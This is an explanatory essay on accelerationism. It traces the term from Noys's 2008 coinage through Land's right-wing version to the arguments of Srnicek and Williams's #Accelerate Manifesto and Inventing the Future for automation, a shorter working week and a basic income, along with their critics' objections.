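# Andy Beckett on left accelerationism: Srnicek, Williams and the politics of automation

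## What did Andy Beckett write about accelerationism, and who coined the word?

Accelerationism is a family of political and philosophical views that favor pushing capitalist or technological change further, whereas most critics of capitalism would slow or resist it. Left accelerationists want to take over the technology developed under capitalism and push it further in order to get beyond capitalism. Right accelerationists, above all the English philosopher Nick Land, hold that capitalism itself is what accelerates, and they want to free it from political restraint. The ideas are older than the word, which entered political theory on a blog in 2008 and circulated among bloggers, philosophers and artists for most of the next decade.

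Accelerationism reached many more people on 11 May 2017, when the British newspaper the Guardian published Andy Beckett's long essay "Accelerationism: How a fringe philosophy predicted the future we live in". Beckett is a journalist who also contributes to the London Review of Books, and his books include histories of Britain in the 1970s and from 1980 to 1982. In 2018, Green European Journal ran his piece on "post-work", the position that paid work should no longer be the centre of life or the condition of an income. Post-work is also a main theme of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, the best-known left accelerationists.

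### The essay as others report it

This description of Beckett's essay relies on published works that quote or summarise it. The longest quotation is in Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a blogger's history of the movement. Beckett writes that accelerationists want technology and capitalism "massively sped up and intensified", especially computers and the most aggressive global kind of business, either because they think this is best for humanity or because they see no alternative. They favour automation and a closer merging of people with digital machines. They often favour deregulation and a much smaller state, and often see value in upheaval for its own sake. They also think people are deluded to believe that anyone can control economic and technological progress.

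Xenogothic's complaint of "libertarian impatience" in that list is partly justified. Deregulation and small government are associated with Land's branch of accelerationism, though Beckett's "often" allows that some accelerationists want neither. He did not qualify his point about control in the same way, and by 2013 Williams was asking for control, calling in the art journal e-flux for a "Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment".

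According to a summary by getAbstract, a company that sells condensed versions of books and articles, Beckett's essay begins with the American science fiction writer Roger Zelazny. It then turns to French Marxists of the 1970s who wanted to let capitalism's self-destructive forces run their course, and to a group of philosophers at Warwick University who produced a right-wing version of accelerationism in the 1990s.

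The fullest evidence about the word's origin is a sentence by Beckett quoted in *Accelerated Times?*, a case study the University of Chichester submitted to the national assessment of British research. Beckett wrote that the label had been in regular use only since 2010, when Benjamin Noys, "a strong critic of the movement" and professor of critical theory at Chichester, "borrowed" it. Noys's own writings confirm that he was hostile to the movement, but they date the coinage two years earlier and cast doubt on whether he borrowed the word.

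### Deleuze and Guattari, and the Warwick group

Nearly everyone discussed here returns to one passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In their view, capitalism detaches people, goods and desires from the customs, places and rules that used to hold them, as when a peasant leaves the village and sells labour by the hour in a city. They call this deterritorialization. At the same time, capitalism binds things again under new rules and reabsorbs the desires it released, which they call reterritorialization.

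They then ask which way a revolutionary should go. One answer at the time was to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised Third World countries to do. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether it might be right to do the opposite, going further with the market's loosening movement to "accelerate the process", a phrase they take from Nietzsche. They say very little about what this would mean in practice, and readers have offered their own interpretations ever since.

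Some of those readers were at Warwick in the 1990s, where Sadie Plant, Land and a circle of students ran the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU. They read French theory alongside cyberpunk novels and jungle, a fast style of electronic dance music. The group included Mark Fisher, who later became a widely read critic of capitalism. Land kept the first half of Deleuze and Guattari's picture, the loosening, but dropped the second half and their caution. In *Nihilism without negativity* (2008), a post on his blog k-punk, Fisher wrote that in Land's scheme Capital was the only agent that mattered, and human beings could either submit and enjoy it or act out their own impotence.

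Calling the whole group right-wing is somewhat too simple. In *A Marxist heresy?*, David Cunningham (2015) points out that its members still claimed capitalism would lose control of the forces it released, and that only Land, in his later writings, gave up the prospect of a non-capitalist future altogether. Land moved to China and joined the Dark Enlightenment, a far-right current whose writers reject democracy and equality and want to hand the state to a chief executive. People now call that position right accelerationism.

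### Noys's coinage

The left strand also started on a blog. On 19 October 2008, while governments were buying up failing banks, Williams posted *Xenoeconomics and Capital Unbound* on his blog, Splintering Bone Ashes. He asked whether the crisis was a real break or business as usual. In a passage that Fisher quoted the next day, Williams proposed embracing capital as an inhuman force, without any hope that markets would bring utopia. He wanted to combine the communist project of making a "new man" with the neoliberal dream of a capitalism free of the state, though the two normally exclude each other.

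Noys answered on 20 October on his blog, Leniency, in a post titled *Accelerationism* (2008). He wrote, "This is a term I've coined", but allowed that someone might have proposed it without his knowledge. He linked to the argument he had in mind, which was almost certainly Williams's, given the date and Fisher's mention of "xenoeconomics" in a post the same day.

The definition Noys gave there was a quotation from himself, and nearly the same sentence appears in his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), in the extract that Williams reproduced in e-flux. Noys had therefore used the word in writing by the autumn of 2008. The University of Chichester also dates the coinage to 2010, but that is the year the book was published. On 3 June 2010, three months before the book came out, the blog Marginal Utility (2010) recommended the word as a useful term in response to an essay by Noys in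 an online magazine.

The book's definition starts from Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Readers of Marx usually take this to mean that capitalism will run up against its own limits. The thinkers Noys was describing replied that one should crash through the barrier by turning capitalism against itself. If capitalism generates the forces that dissolve it, they reasoned, it should be made more radical, on the principle of "the worse the better". Noys called this an exotic variety of *la politique du pire*, French for a politics that welcomes bad conditions because of what it hopes they will lead to.

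He meant three French works in particular, which *Is there a Future for Accelerationism* describes as responses to the failed revolt of May 1968: *Anti-Oedipus*, Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) and Jean Baudrillard's *Symbolic Exchange and Death*. Lyotard went furthest, claiming in a notorious passage that English workers had enjoyed the ruin of their bodies in the mines and factories and the break-up of their families and villages. In the blog post, Noys called *Libidinal Economy* "the book of accelerationism".

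Noys's objections are clearest in Eurozine's *Apocalypse, tendency, crisis*, the essay that *Marginal Utility* had picked up. First, he objects that expecting the worst to produce the good assumes history is on one's side. Noys thought the defeats of the 1960s and 1970s should have ended that belief on the left. The Italian Marxist Antonio Negri, whom he also counts as an accelerationist, had instead treated those defeats as hidden victories, declaring that communism was already growing inside capitalism. Second, Noys follows the historian Gopal Balakrishnan, who argued that an appearance of cultural and technological dynamism had hidden slowing growth in the real economy since the 1970s. If so, the accelerationists had accepted capitalism's flattering account of itself and were relying on an economic acceleration that was not happening.

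The second objection is stronger, since it would hold even if every accelerationist gave up on providence. The charge of "the worse the better" is harder to support. In the passage from *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari call for more loosening, not more misery, and Noys grants that they "put the brakes on" before reaching conclusions like Lyotard's. The phrase does fit Lyotard, though oddly, because he denies that worse conditions were simply worse for the people who lived through them.

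In the 2008 post, Noys himself preferred an image from the German critic Walter Benjamin. Marx had called revolutions the locomotives of world history, but Benjamin suggested that they might instead be the passengers reaching for the emergency brake.

Fisher adopted the new word within hours, without Noys's hostility. He called Williams's position "left Landianism" and immediately saw its weakness. Land's theory needed no human agents, because he thought capital would do everything. But Williams thought somebody had to help capital turn into something else, and Fisher asked what group would be both willing and able to do it. He also asked how anyone could use the structures of capitalism against the state without repeating neoliberalism. Eight days later, in k-punk's *Spectres Of Accelerationism* (2008), he wondered whether the idea had any "political correlate at all".

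Fisher stayed interested in accelerationism despite those doubts. In the first Fisher memorial lecture, in 2018, the artist and writer Kodwo Eshun praised his gift for creating movements and singled out a 2011 symposium on accelerationism, according to *k-punk*, a London Review of Books review of Fisher's collected writings.

### Did the word come from a novel?

Beckett's word "borrowed" implies that the term had an earlier source. The Chichester case study omits some words after "borrowed", but according to getAbstract, the essay starts with Zelazny, and Noys is commonly said to have taken the word from Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967).

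The word certainly appears there. Willems (2014) retells the plot in *Every Which Way but Loose*, a review of Noys's second book on the subject, *Malign Velocities* (2014). An elite of planetary colonists poses as a pantheon of Hindu gods and subjugates its descendants. The accelerationists want to share the gods' knowledge and powers with everyone below, so that "there would no longer be any gods, only men".

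Willems also quotes *Malign Velocities*, where Noys says that the term occurs in the novel, "which I'd read", and attributes the coincidence to the unconscious. His 2008 post supports this, because in it he wondered whether anybody had proposed the term before. Someone knowingly citing a famous, prize-winning novel would have had little reason to wonder that. The meanings differ too, since Noys based his definition on Marx and the French theorists, and nothing in it recalls Zelazny's gods. "Borrowed" is therefore fair only if a writer can borrow without noticing. Oddly, the novel's doctrine, which would give everyone the powers that a few keep for themselves, is closer to what Srnicek and Williams later wanted than to anything Noys was attacking.

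### How the left took up the word

Noys coined "accelerationism" as a term of criticism, prompted by a post by Williams, and its targets adopted it. In 2013 Williams and Srnicek wrote the *#Accelerate Manifesto*, which made it the name of a programme for steering technology towards a postcapitalist future. The usual account, in which a critic named some French theory of the 1970s and a younger left later claimed the name, omits Williams's part in the word's origin.

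Srnicek and Williams explained what drove them in *Speed Trials* (Srnicek and Williams, 2015), a conversation with the curator Mohammad Salemy. Williams said he went with great anticipation to a 2009 conference in London on the idea of communism. Some of the most celebrated philosophers of the left were speaking, in the middle of what he saw as capitalism's worst crisis for seventy years, but he found that none of them had a strategy for making use of it. Srnicek had studied the same philosophers and found that their concepts explained very little about the crash, so he turned to political economy. He then took part in the British student protests and was at Occupy London, part of the 2011 movement whose supporters camped in city squares and financial districts to protest against inequality and the power of banks. He remembered the solidarity and the sense that things might change. "But nothing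 changed in the end", he said, and the manifesto came out of the need to understand why.

This recollection dates from after the manifesto had become well known, and it doesn't quite fit the chronology. Williams was already arguing for the embrace of capital in October 2008, before the conference and three years before Occupy, so the failed protests can't have given him his interest in acceleration. They may well explain why he changed his mind about what to accelerate. In 2008 he wanted to accelerate capital itself, set free from the state. By 2013 he was arguing in e-flux that capital alone would not deliver a new society, that Land had confused speed with acceleration, and that only political action could release technology's potential. This at least began to answer Fisher's question about agency, since Williams now expected a rebuilt left to be the agent.

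Williams credited the word to Noys in that essay and noted its "characteristically critical register" before adopting it himself. Writing from the other side of the debate, Land also acknowledges in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that Noys named accelerationism, and did so critically, but he insists that it was already there "in its entirety" in Deleuze and Guattari.

Noys, who coined the word, was critical of accelerationism. In *Malign Velocities*, he treats the wish to go faster as a symptom of the misery and pain of work under capitalism, and he traces it from the Italian Futurists through Soviet Russia to cyberpunk. He granted that the new accelerationists had drawn attention to how insecure work had become, but objected that they still expected technology to solve the problem.

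## What did the 2013 #Accelerate Manifesto argue?

On 14 May 2013, Williams and Srnicek (2013) published *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* on Critical Legal Thinking, a website for radical legal and political theory. It has 37 numbered theses in three parts: a diagnosis of the present, a short discussion of earlier accelerationism, and a programme. A number such as 3.5 means the fifth thesis of the third part.

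The #Accelerate Manifesto starts with climate breakdown, which Srnicek and Williams consider the gravest threat (1.2). They add shortages of water and energy, the austerity that followed the 2008 crash, and automation, which they expected to lower living standards even for the former middle classes of rich countries. They think politics has no answer to any of this. Neoliberalism, the programme of privatisation, deregulation and free markets, has dominated since 1979, and governments responded to the crash with more of it (1.4). "The future has been cancelled", they write (1.3), meaning that political imagination has stalled and nobody offers a different kind of society.

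Williams and Srnicek hold the left partly responsible (1.5). Its parties wanted to return to Keynesian economics, in which the state spends to keep up demand and employment, although the conditions behind its post-war success had gone. The unions were too weak to do more than limit the damage. The newer protest movements spent their energy on how they ran their own meetings, and often retreated into local community. Williams and Srnicek call this last tendency "folk politics" (3.1), meaning a preference for the local, for direct action and for "horizontalism", or organising without leaders or ranks. They object that folk politics creates small, temporary spaces outside capitalism, while capitalism is global, abstract and rooted in everyday infrastructure. They also argue that tactics such as marches and occupations become less effective as opponents learn how to deal with them, and that activists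 who keep repeating them are mostly comforting themselves (3.12).

The media theorist McKenzie Wark disagreed with the manifesto about folk politics in *#Celerity: A Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, a friendly reply with matching thesis numbers, which the arts and humanities wiki Monoskop dates to the same month. Wark (2013) later described two of her own earlier books as accelerationist before the word existed, so she was criticising a position close to her own. Her example is the pesticide DDT, which she thinks did so much damage because popular protest did not feed back into the experts' decisions. On this view, experts need folk politics to find out what they have got wrong. Williams and Srnicek could accept that much, since they say only that direct action is not "sufficient" (3.12) and they welcome experiments with tactics they dislike (3.15). But Wark's argument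 counts against their claim in 3.1 that the failure of folk politics was built in from the beginning.

### Speed and acceleration

Part 2 is largely an argument with Nick Land, who thought that capitalist speed alone could bring about a global technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Williams and Srnicek reply that Land "confuses speed with acceleration" (2.2). In their view, capitalism moves fast, but only within limits that never change. A company can bring out a new phone every year, for example, without bringing anyone closer to a different way of living. The limits are that production has to yield a profit, a pool of unemployed people keeps wages down, and money goes wherever the return is highest (2.3).

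For Srnicek and Williams, acceleration is "navigational", meaning it includes finding out where to go. They also bring back the idea of reterritorialization, which Land had dropped. Their example is that Thatcher and Reagan freed the markets while preaching Victorian family values (2.3).

The anarchist writer William Gillis (2015) complains in *Highly Derivative* that Srnicek and Williams have given up the exact meaning of acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes, for something loose and evocative. That is a little unfair, because velocity includes direction as well as speed, so a car that turns a corner at a steady speed is accelerating. The manifesto's usage is closer to the physics definition than it looks, though Srnicek and Williams don't appeal to physics.

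David Cunningham's objection in *A Marxist heresy?* is harder to answer. He points out that speeding up and steering are different, and that the programme in part 3 is mostly about steering. Its key word, he says, is "repurposing". He quotes the theorist Patricia Reed, who joked that the text would never have become so popular if its label had accurately described redesigning infrastructure and institutions towards other ends. The manifesto's wording supports him. In 3.7 Williams and Srnicek say they want "to accelerate the process of technological evolution", which means making it go faster, and they never explain how this relates to the navigational kind of acceleration.

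A month after the manifesto, the Italian theorist Franco Berardi (2013) argued in *Accelerationism Questioned from the Point of View of the Body* that acceleration strengthens capital. He attributes two assumptions to accelerationists: that faster production makes capitalism unstable, and that the possibilities inside capitalism are bound to unfold. He replies to the first that capital's power "is not based on stability". In his account, capital profits from catastrophes and runs on automatic procedures that are quicker than any human decision. People cannot keep up, so they panic and lose the capacity to act together, which any revolt depends on. He replies to the second that a possibility will not necessarily be realized.

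Williams and Srnicek hold neither view. They deny that capitalism is the agent of true acceleration (2.7), call the hidden potential of technology a "wager" (3.6), and name slow collapse as the alternative if the left fails (3.23). Berardi's essay discusses Deleuze and Guattari and the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, and his criticism fits Williams's 2008 blog post better than the manifesto. Another article, *Critique of Accelerationism*, sets Berardi against Williams and Srnicek and summarises his position as the claim that acceleration as such only adds to the power of capital. Williams and Srnicek could agree with that, because they say something close to it about Land. Berardi's remarks on exhaustion do apply to them, however. They note that neoliberalism has reduced neither work nor stress (3.3), but they do not consider that tired and anxious people may be unable to carry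 out a programme as demanding as theirs.

### Repurposing what capitalism built

The economic argument in part 3 is the old Marxist one that capitalism first develops technology and later holds it back (3.3, 3.22). As evidence, Williams and Srnicek cite patent wars and an endless series of slightly better gadgets where people had once expected space travel. They also cite the economist John Maynard Keynes, who forecast in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day. Work has instead spread into the rest of life (3.2). They do not want to return to Fordism, the post-war economy of mass factory work. It gave male workers security in return for a lifetime of boredom, and it rested on colonial hierarchy, racism and the subjection of women (3.4).

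Srnicek and Williams conclude that the left does not need to destroy the infrastructure of neoliberalism and should take it over for common ends (3.5). This infrastructure includes the systems that run production, finance, logistics and consumption (3.11). The software a supermarket chain uses to predict demand and route its lorries, for instance, might work just as well for a public food service. They borrow the term "pre-adaptation" from biology, where it means a feature that turns out to be useful for something new, as feathers did for flight. Existing technology may have many such features (3.6).

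Wark doubts that it is so simple. All existing infrastructures, she writes, were designed on the assumption that resource use will keep growing and labour will be exploited. In *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State*, the philosopher Nina Power (2015) takes up Wark's related point that the forces of production are also energy systems, and accuses accelerationists of treating technology as if it moved itself. This objection applies directly to the manifesto. Williams and Srnicek begin with the climate, yet part 3 has no thesis on how to power the repurposed economy or keep it within ecological limits.

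Cunningham similarly argues that capitalism has shaped finance and logistics so deeply that nobody can simply lift them out of it. He grants that some parts might be usable, but asks how anyone is to tell which. Williams and Srnicek concede in thesis 3.11 that current platforms are biased towards capitalist relations, but they give no test for telling which ones are usable. Cunningham also says that they refer in the manifesto to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, and hint at putting it to better use, but none of the 37 theses mentions it.

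In thesis 3.7, Williams and Srnicek write, "Never believe that technology will be sufficient to save us". They want better technology because the left needs it to win social conflicts, and they call anyone who expects technical progress alone to dissolve those conflicts a techno-utopian. They are more careful here than the accelerationists Noys describes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025). Noys thinks that accelerationists largely replaced the left's fear of technology with love.

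Power finds this evasive because it leaves open which comes first. If capitalism is holding technology back, the left has to win before technology can advance, but according to 3.7 technology has to advance for the left to win. The manifesto leaves room for the left to start with tools that already exist, such as economic models and data analysis (3.9), and release the rest after it has won. But Williams and Srnicek never set out that order, and Power is right that accelerationism needs one.

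### Planning, and the example of Cybersyn

Williams and Srnicek think it is naive to expect people to invent a new economy spontaneously after a revolution (3.8). They want planning, and they want the left to learn the mathematics for it, including network analysis, big data and agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individual actors to see what results from their behaviour (3.9). They admit that blind faith in mathematical models contributed to the 2008 crash, but they blame the authority people gave the models, not the mathematics.

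Their main example is Project Cybersyn (3.10), which Salvador Allende's socialist government built in Chile in the early 1970s. According to *Transitional programme*, a review in Radical Philosophy, it was a joint effort by Allende, Fernando Flores, who was in charge of nationalising industry, and the British management theorist Stafford Beer. According to the New Statesman, some 500 telex machines sent figures on output, energy use and labour from factories across the country to two mainframe computers in Santiago. The designers hoped to avoid the waste of Soviet planning and to let workers take part in management.

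Cybersyn ended too soon to provide much evidence on whether computers can help to plan an economy. Eden Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that the armed forces attacked the presidential palace on 11 September 1973, and that Allende was dead by two in the afternoon. Williams and Srnicek attribute the project's failure to "political and technological constraints", a phrase that understates the coup.

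Gillis mocks the example, but he is making a serious argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want and can make is scattered among millions of them. Market prices bring some of it together, but a planning office never has it. Gillis grants that a modern Cybersyn might prevent famine, because people's need for food is fairly constant, but he doubts that it could satisfy their varied desires. Wark, though critical of the market, similarly says that planners always leave somebody out, and that what those people knew always turns out to matter, as the ecological disasters of Soviet planning showed.

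Srnicek and Williams anticipated part of this. Their "Promethean politics" of maximal mastery (3.21), named after the Greek Titan who stole fire from the gods, stops short of total control. In the same thesis, they reject the clockwork universe of the mathematician Laplace, in which anyone with enough information could calculate the future. They expect to estimate likely ranges of outcomes, act, and improvise as they learn. In *Speed Trials*, Srnicek later defined Prometheanism even more modestly, as at minimum the claim that people can intervene in the world and build a better one. Srnicek and Williams also told Varn and Cankovich (2013), in *The Speed of Future Thought*, that they rejected the centralised Soviet system.

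Williams and Srnicek do not propose a central office with perfect foresight, so criticism of one does not apply to them. Hayek's problem still does. They told the same interviewers that a planned system could distribute goods more rationally than the market, but they do not explain, there or in the manifesto, how such a system would learn what people want. They write that the "command of The Plan must be married to the improvised order of The Network" (3.14), which states the difficulty but does not solve it.

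Cunningham also notices how old these examples are. Cybersyn, the Soviet experiments with cybernetics and the space programmes (3.22) all belong to the middle decades of the twentieth century, and he detects nostalgia for a time when socialism could look more modern than capitalism. Srnicek and Williams are fairly open about this, calling for "a recovery of lost possible futures" (1.6). Srnicek defended drawing on the past in a 2017 conversation with Artem Gureev (2018), in *Beyond Endless Winter*. He said that people imagine the future by recombining pieces of the past because they have nothing else to work with.

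### Democracy and rule by experts

Section 3.13 has given more offence than any other part of the manifesto. In it, Williams and Srnicek say that the left fetishises openness and inclusion, and that "Secrecy, verticality, and exclusion all have their place". By verticality they mean a chain of command. In 3.14 they define democracy by its goal, which they call collective self-mastery, and treat votes and assemblies only as means to it. People achieve self-mastery when they understand the forces that shape their lives well enough to govern them. On this definition, an organisation with firm leadership that gave its members real control over the economy would be more democratic than an open assembly that never changed anything.

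Gillis sees this as the voice of an academic elite that longs to rule as technocrats, experts who govern because of their expertise. He overstates his case when he writes that Srnicek and Williams want to throw out anything resembling horizontalism. They ask for vertical authority "in addition to" horizontal forms, require it to be legitimate and under collective control (3.14), and warn that centralisation is as deadly to the left as sectarianism (3.15). They favour an "ecology of organisations" with no single one in command. Negri (2014), in *Reflections on the “Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics”*, read these passages sympathetically and found no new illusions of centralism in them.

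The charge still has force, because a definition of democracy by its goal is easy to abuse. Any ruler can claim to serve collective self-mastery, and secrecy makes it harder for people to check that claim through votes and open meetings. Secrecy is reasonable enough in a campaign, where a union does not tell the employer when it will strike, but Williams and Srnicek move from campaigning in 3.13 to authority in general in 3.14 without acknowledging the difference. They insist on collective control but suggest no way of exercising it. Wark objects on more practical grounds that too much closure leaves an organisation short of information.

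Williams answered the charge of technocracy in *Speed Trials*. He said the word usually means experts who settle technical questions without challenging the assumptions of neoliberal capitalism, and that he and Srnicek opposed this. But by that definition, hardly any anti-capitalist could be a technocrat. It also leaves out the experts Gillis was worried about, who would be in charge after capitalism.

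### The three goals

Williams and Srnicek end with three medium-term goals. They want an intellectual infrastructure modelled on the Mont Pelerin Society (3.16), which Hayek founded in 1947 for defenders of the free market, when few governments would listen to them. Its members and the think tanks around them spent decades developing ideas and policies, and had them ready when the post-war order ran into trouble in the 1970s. A left version would develop economic models and a vision of the good life, and build institutions to spread them. They also want media reform that brings the press and broadcasters as close as possible to popular control, because traditional outlets still frame the news and can pay for investigations (3.17). Finally, they want to rebuild class power out of many scattered groups, often people in insecure work, since they don't believe a united global working class already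 exists (3.18).

Critics objected most to the Mont Pelerin model. Wark calls it a retreat to the mountain and compares it to the fantasy of a new prince of Syracuse, after the ruler Plato tried and failed to turn into a philosopher. It reminds Cunningham of Saint-Simon, the early nineteenth-century French thinker who wanted scientists and industrialists to run society. Both critics treat the society of thinkers as the whole plan, but Williams and Srnicek say in 3.19 that none of the three goals is enough alone and that each should strengthen the others. Williams and Srnicek's comparison with Mont Pelerin is weaker on funding, because free-market ideas suited very rich people. They know that the left needs funds, and list governments, unions and individual benefactors as possible sources (3.20), but they give no reason why a rich benefactor would pay for the end of capitalism.

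Cunningham's best objection is that the call for a Promethean politics is "profoundly uncertain as to who its Prometheus is to be". Negri read the whole text as an argument for liberating "cognitive labour", the class of people who work with knowledge and information. But Williams and Srnicek describe the elite of intellectual workers as tiny and shrinking every year as automation advances (2.4), so that agent was Negri's own addition. They rely instead on a coalition (3.18), which somebody would first have to put together. When Gureev asked Srnicek in 2017 for examples of horizontal and vertical organisation working together, Srnicek named the Spanish party Podemos, with its local circles, and Momentum, a grassroots movement linked to the British Labour Party. He called them experiments to learn from, but warned against copying them.

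## What did Inventing the Future demand, and has its case for automation held up?

In 2015 Srnicek and Williams expanded the manifesto's economic programme into a book, *Inventing the Future: Postcapitalism and a World Without Work*. They repeat their case against folk politics and for a Mont Pelerin of the left, but their main subject is work. In his review for the London Review of Books, Owen Hatherley called the manifesto wilfully offensive and found the book more sober, since Srnicek and Williams now wanted converts.

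### People the economy does not need

The book's diagnosis rests on Marx's idea of a "surplus population", people whom employers need only occasionally or not at all. As the legal scholar Danaher (2015) explains the reasoning in *Demanding a Post-Work World*, peasants were poor but could live off land they shared. Capitalism took them off that land, which left anyone without a wage with no livelihood. Danaher thinks this account makes life before capitalism sound better than it was. He is probably right, but the argument about the present does not depend on how good that life was.

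As present-day evidence, Srnicek and Williams cite a rise in the normal rate of unemployment, from 1 or 2 per cent in rich countries in the 1950s and 1960s to about 5.5 per cent in the United States, and more in Europe, by 2015. They also cite zero-hours contracts and poor countries that lose factory jobs soon after gaining them. They see slums, mass imprisonment and border controls as ways of managing the people left without work.

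Many of these people have jobs. British unemployment had fallen to 5.3 per cent in 2015, but in *The Future Isn't Working*, an article addressed to the Labour Party, Srnicek and Williams (2015) noted that nearly six million workers earned less than their local living wage. Two-thirds of the jobs created after the financial crisis were in self-employment. They cited a well-known Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs could be automated within two decades, but they did not expect mass unemployment. They thought "a decreasing number of good jobs" more likely, because people who need an income will take bad work, and managers can push staff harder when many others are applying for jobs. Williams told Vice, in *How to Welcome the Robots That Will Steal All Our Jobs*, that the left could no longer help poorer people in its traditional way, by giving them jobs.

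### The four demands

Srnicek and Williams therefore ask for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Srnicek's lecture slides, *Towards a Post-Work World* (2017), present the shorter week as a three-day weekend and the weaker work ethic as "an ethic of play". Srnicek and Williams use "full automation" to mean that machines should take over as much drudgery as possible, and they accept that there will be technical, economic and moral limits. The basic income has to be enough to live on, go to everyone and come on top of other welfare, unlike right-wing versions that would replace the welfare state.

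Each demand covers a gap in the others. Automation alone leaves people without wages, a shorter week alone cuts the pay of those who can least afford it, and a basic income too small to live on would leave people as dependent on employers as before. The work ethic matters because it decides whether voters will accept any of this. President Nixon considered a basic income, and in the interview *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (Srnicek and Butler, 2018), Srnicek blamed its failure partly on the American habit of dividing the poor into deserving and undeserving. Poor white people would have gained, he said, but many resented a scheme that put them in the same category as poor black people.

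### Dear labour and cheap machines

Srnicek and Williams think governments can speed up automation. Gabriel Levy's review of the book, *Technological utopias nuts and bolts* (The Pensive Quill, 2016), lists the policies they name: state investment, research into machines that replace workers, and higher minimum wages, which give firms a reason to automate by raising the cost of labour.

In an invented example, a machine costs £30,000 a year and does the work of two people. If they earn £14,000 each, they cost £28,000, so the firm keeps them. If their wages rise to £16,000 each, they cost £32,000, and the firm saves £2,000 by buying the machine. A legal minimum can raise wages, and so can a shortage of labour. If everyone works fewer hours, or a basic income lets people refuse the worst jobs, employers have to offer more. Higher wages then lead firms to buy more machines, which reduce the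 work left to do and make an even shorter working week possible.

Low wages can discourage automation, as hand car washes show. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Automation robots and the end of work myth* points out that British drivers tend to get their cars washed by immigrant workers because this costs less than the automatic version. Mainstream economists also accept that wages affect automation. After Britain introduced its National Living Wage in 2016, at £7.20 an hour for people over 25, the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned that it might lead employers to automate. The RSA, a British charity that studies social policy, doubted that thousands would lose their jobs and thought more automation would be welcome.

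The same invented firm also shows why the mechanism does not pay for the free time. Suppose it employs ten people for 40 hours a week. With the machine it needs 320 hours of labour instead of 400, so all ten could work a four-day week of 32 hours. If it pays by the hour, each person's income falls from £16,000 to £12,800. Making up the loss for all ten takes £32,000 a year, but the firm has saved only £2,000. Left to itself, it will dismiss two people and keep the other eight on full hours. A shorter week without a pay cut therefore needs money from profits, taxes or higher output, and expensive labour does not determine who provides it.

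Srnicek has since described another obstacle to automation, when Butler asked him about Brexit. He said that fewer immigrants would mean fewer workers and so more demand for robots, but he expected weak growth and uncertainty to outweigh this by stopping firms from investing in anything. A firm that fears losing its customers is unlikely to buy a £30,000 machine, even if its workers are expensive.

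Danaher found a problem later in the process, when automation takes away the bargaining power that scarce labour gives workers. A strike by London train drivers works because the trains need drivers. If machines can do nearly everything, workers have little left to withhold, and Danaher could not find any discussion of this in the book. It seems to follow that workers would have to win the basic income and the shorter week while employers still need them.

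### The dropped label and Beckett's second article

The word "accelerationism" hardly appears in *Inventing the Future*. Srnicek said in Beckett's 2017 essay that the word had become "too popularised". He added that he and Williams were not simply after more speed, since anyone who campaigns for shorter hours wants people's lives to "slow down". That accurately describes the book's second demand, for shorter hours, but its first demand, for automation, still calls for acceleration. In a sentence quoted by Alexander Galloway, Srnicek and Williams say that the trend towards automation "should be enthusiastically accelerated".

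Eight months after that essay, Beckett wrote about Srnicek again in a Guardian article on post-work, an edited version of which appeared in Green European Journal. *Post-Work* (Beckett, 2018) places Srnicek in a loose transatlantic network that includes the anthropologist David Graeber, the social theorist Helen Hester and the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt. Beckett thinks work is failing on its own terms. About eight million British people in poverty, almost two-thirds of the total, lived in households where someone had a job. He also argues that present working hours are neither natural nor fixed, since the average Western working week shrank from about 80 hours to about 40 between 1800 and the 1970s.

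His most striking example comes from 1974, when a fuel shortage and a miners' strike led the British government to impose a three-day week. A survey of companies found that productivity rose by about 5 per cent. Beckett adds that working days got longer and most people's earnings fell. Two months of emergency are weak evidence for a permanent change, and a basic income would have to make up for the lost earnings.

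Beckett also reports evidence against the post-work case. In 1989 two Chicago psychologists gave pagers to 78 employees and asked them at random moments how they felt. The employees reported many more positive feelings at work than in their free time, which they mostly spent watching television and resting without enjoying it. Supporters of post-work reply that the ability to use free time is like a muscle that has wasted away. They may be right, but they could have said this whatever the experiment had found, and testing it would require people with much more free time.

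The sharpest critic Beckett interviewed was Frederick Harry Pitts, an academic who had once supported post-work and had worked in call centres. Pitts noticed that the creative, collaborative life that post-work promises resembles the one journalists and academics already lead. He also thought some socialists had tired of fighting to improve work and hoped that abolishing it would end the conflict for them. Beckett concedes that less work for less pay is "a hard sell" when wages are low.

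### Technology, nature and human nature

Galloway, a media theorist at New York University, makes a similar complaint about privilege in the title of his essay, *Brometheanism*. He says that the people who suffer most from unequal technological change are not "young white male academics living in England". He likes the ambition of *Inventing the Future* but finds almost nothing in it about actual machines, so readers have to assume that suitable technology exists. He also points out that automation makes some of the remaining jobs less skilled, moves others abroad, and creates new ones for the people who build and repair the machines.

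This is a real gap, because a programme for automating drudgery should consider what new drudgery it might create. Galloway is less fair when he says that Srnicek and Williams don't deal adequately with unemployment and surplus populations, since their argument starts there. He does make good use of the Prometheus story. In Plato's version, humans who have fire and technical skill still fight one another, so Zeus sends Hermes to give them respect and a sense of justice, which everyone must share, although skills can belong to specialists.

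Some of the most useful criticism came from sympathisers. In November 2015 the international relations blog The Disorder of Things held a symposium on the book. Joseph Kay, who favours automating toil, objected to its omissions on ecology and to its claim that caution is usually not the better path. Sophie Lewis and David Bell asked whose labour would sustain the post-work future and whom that future would leave out. Aggie Hirst and Tom Houseman compared the plan for a left hegemony, in which left-wing ideas would become the default assumptions of politics, to building a Mechagodzilla to fight Godzilla.

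In *Reinventing the Future*, Srnicek and Williams accepted that the questions about ecology, care and poor countries were essential. They answered by imagining four post-work worlds: one racist and neocolonial, one ecologically unsustainable, one misogynist and one that the left would want. This was a large concession, because a society could meet all four demands for its own citizens while foreign miners and unpaid women bore the burden. The demands alone therefore cannot bring about the world the left would want.

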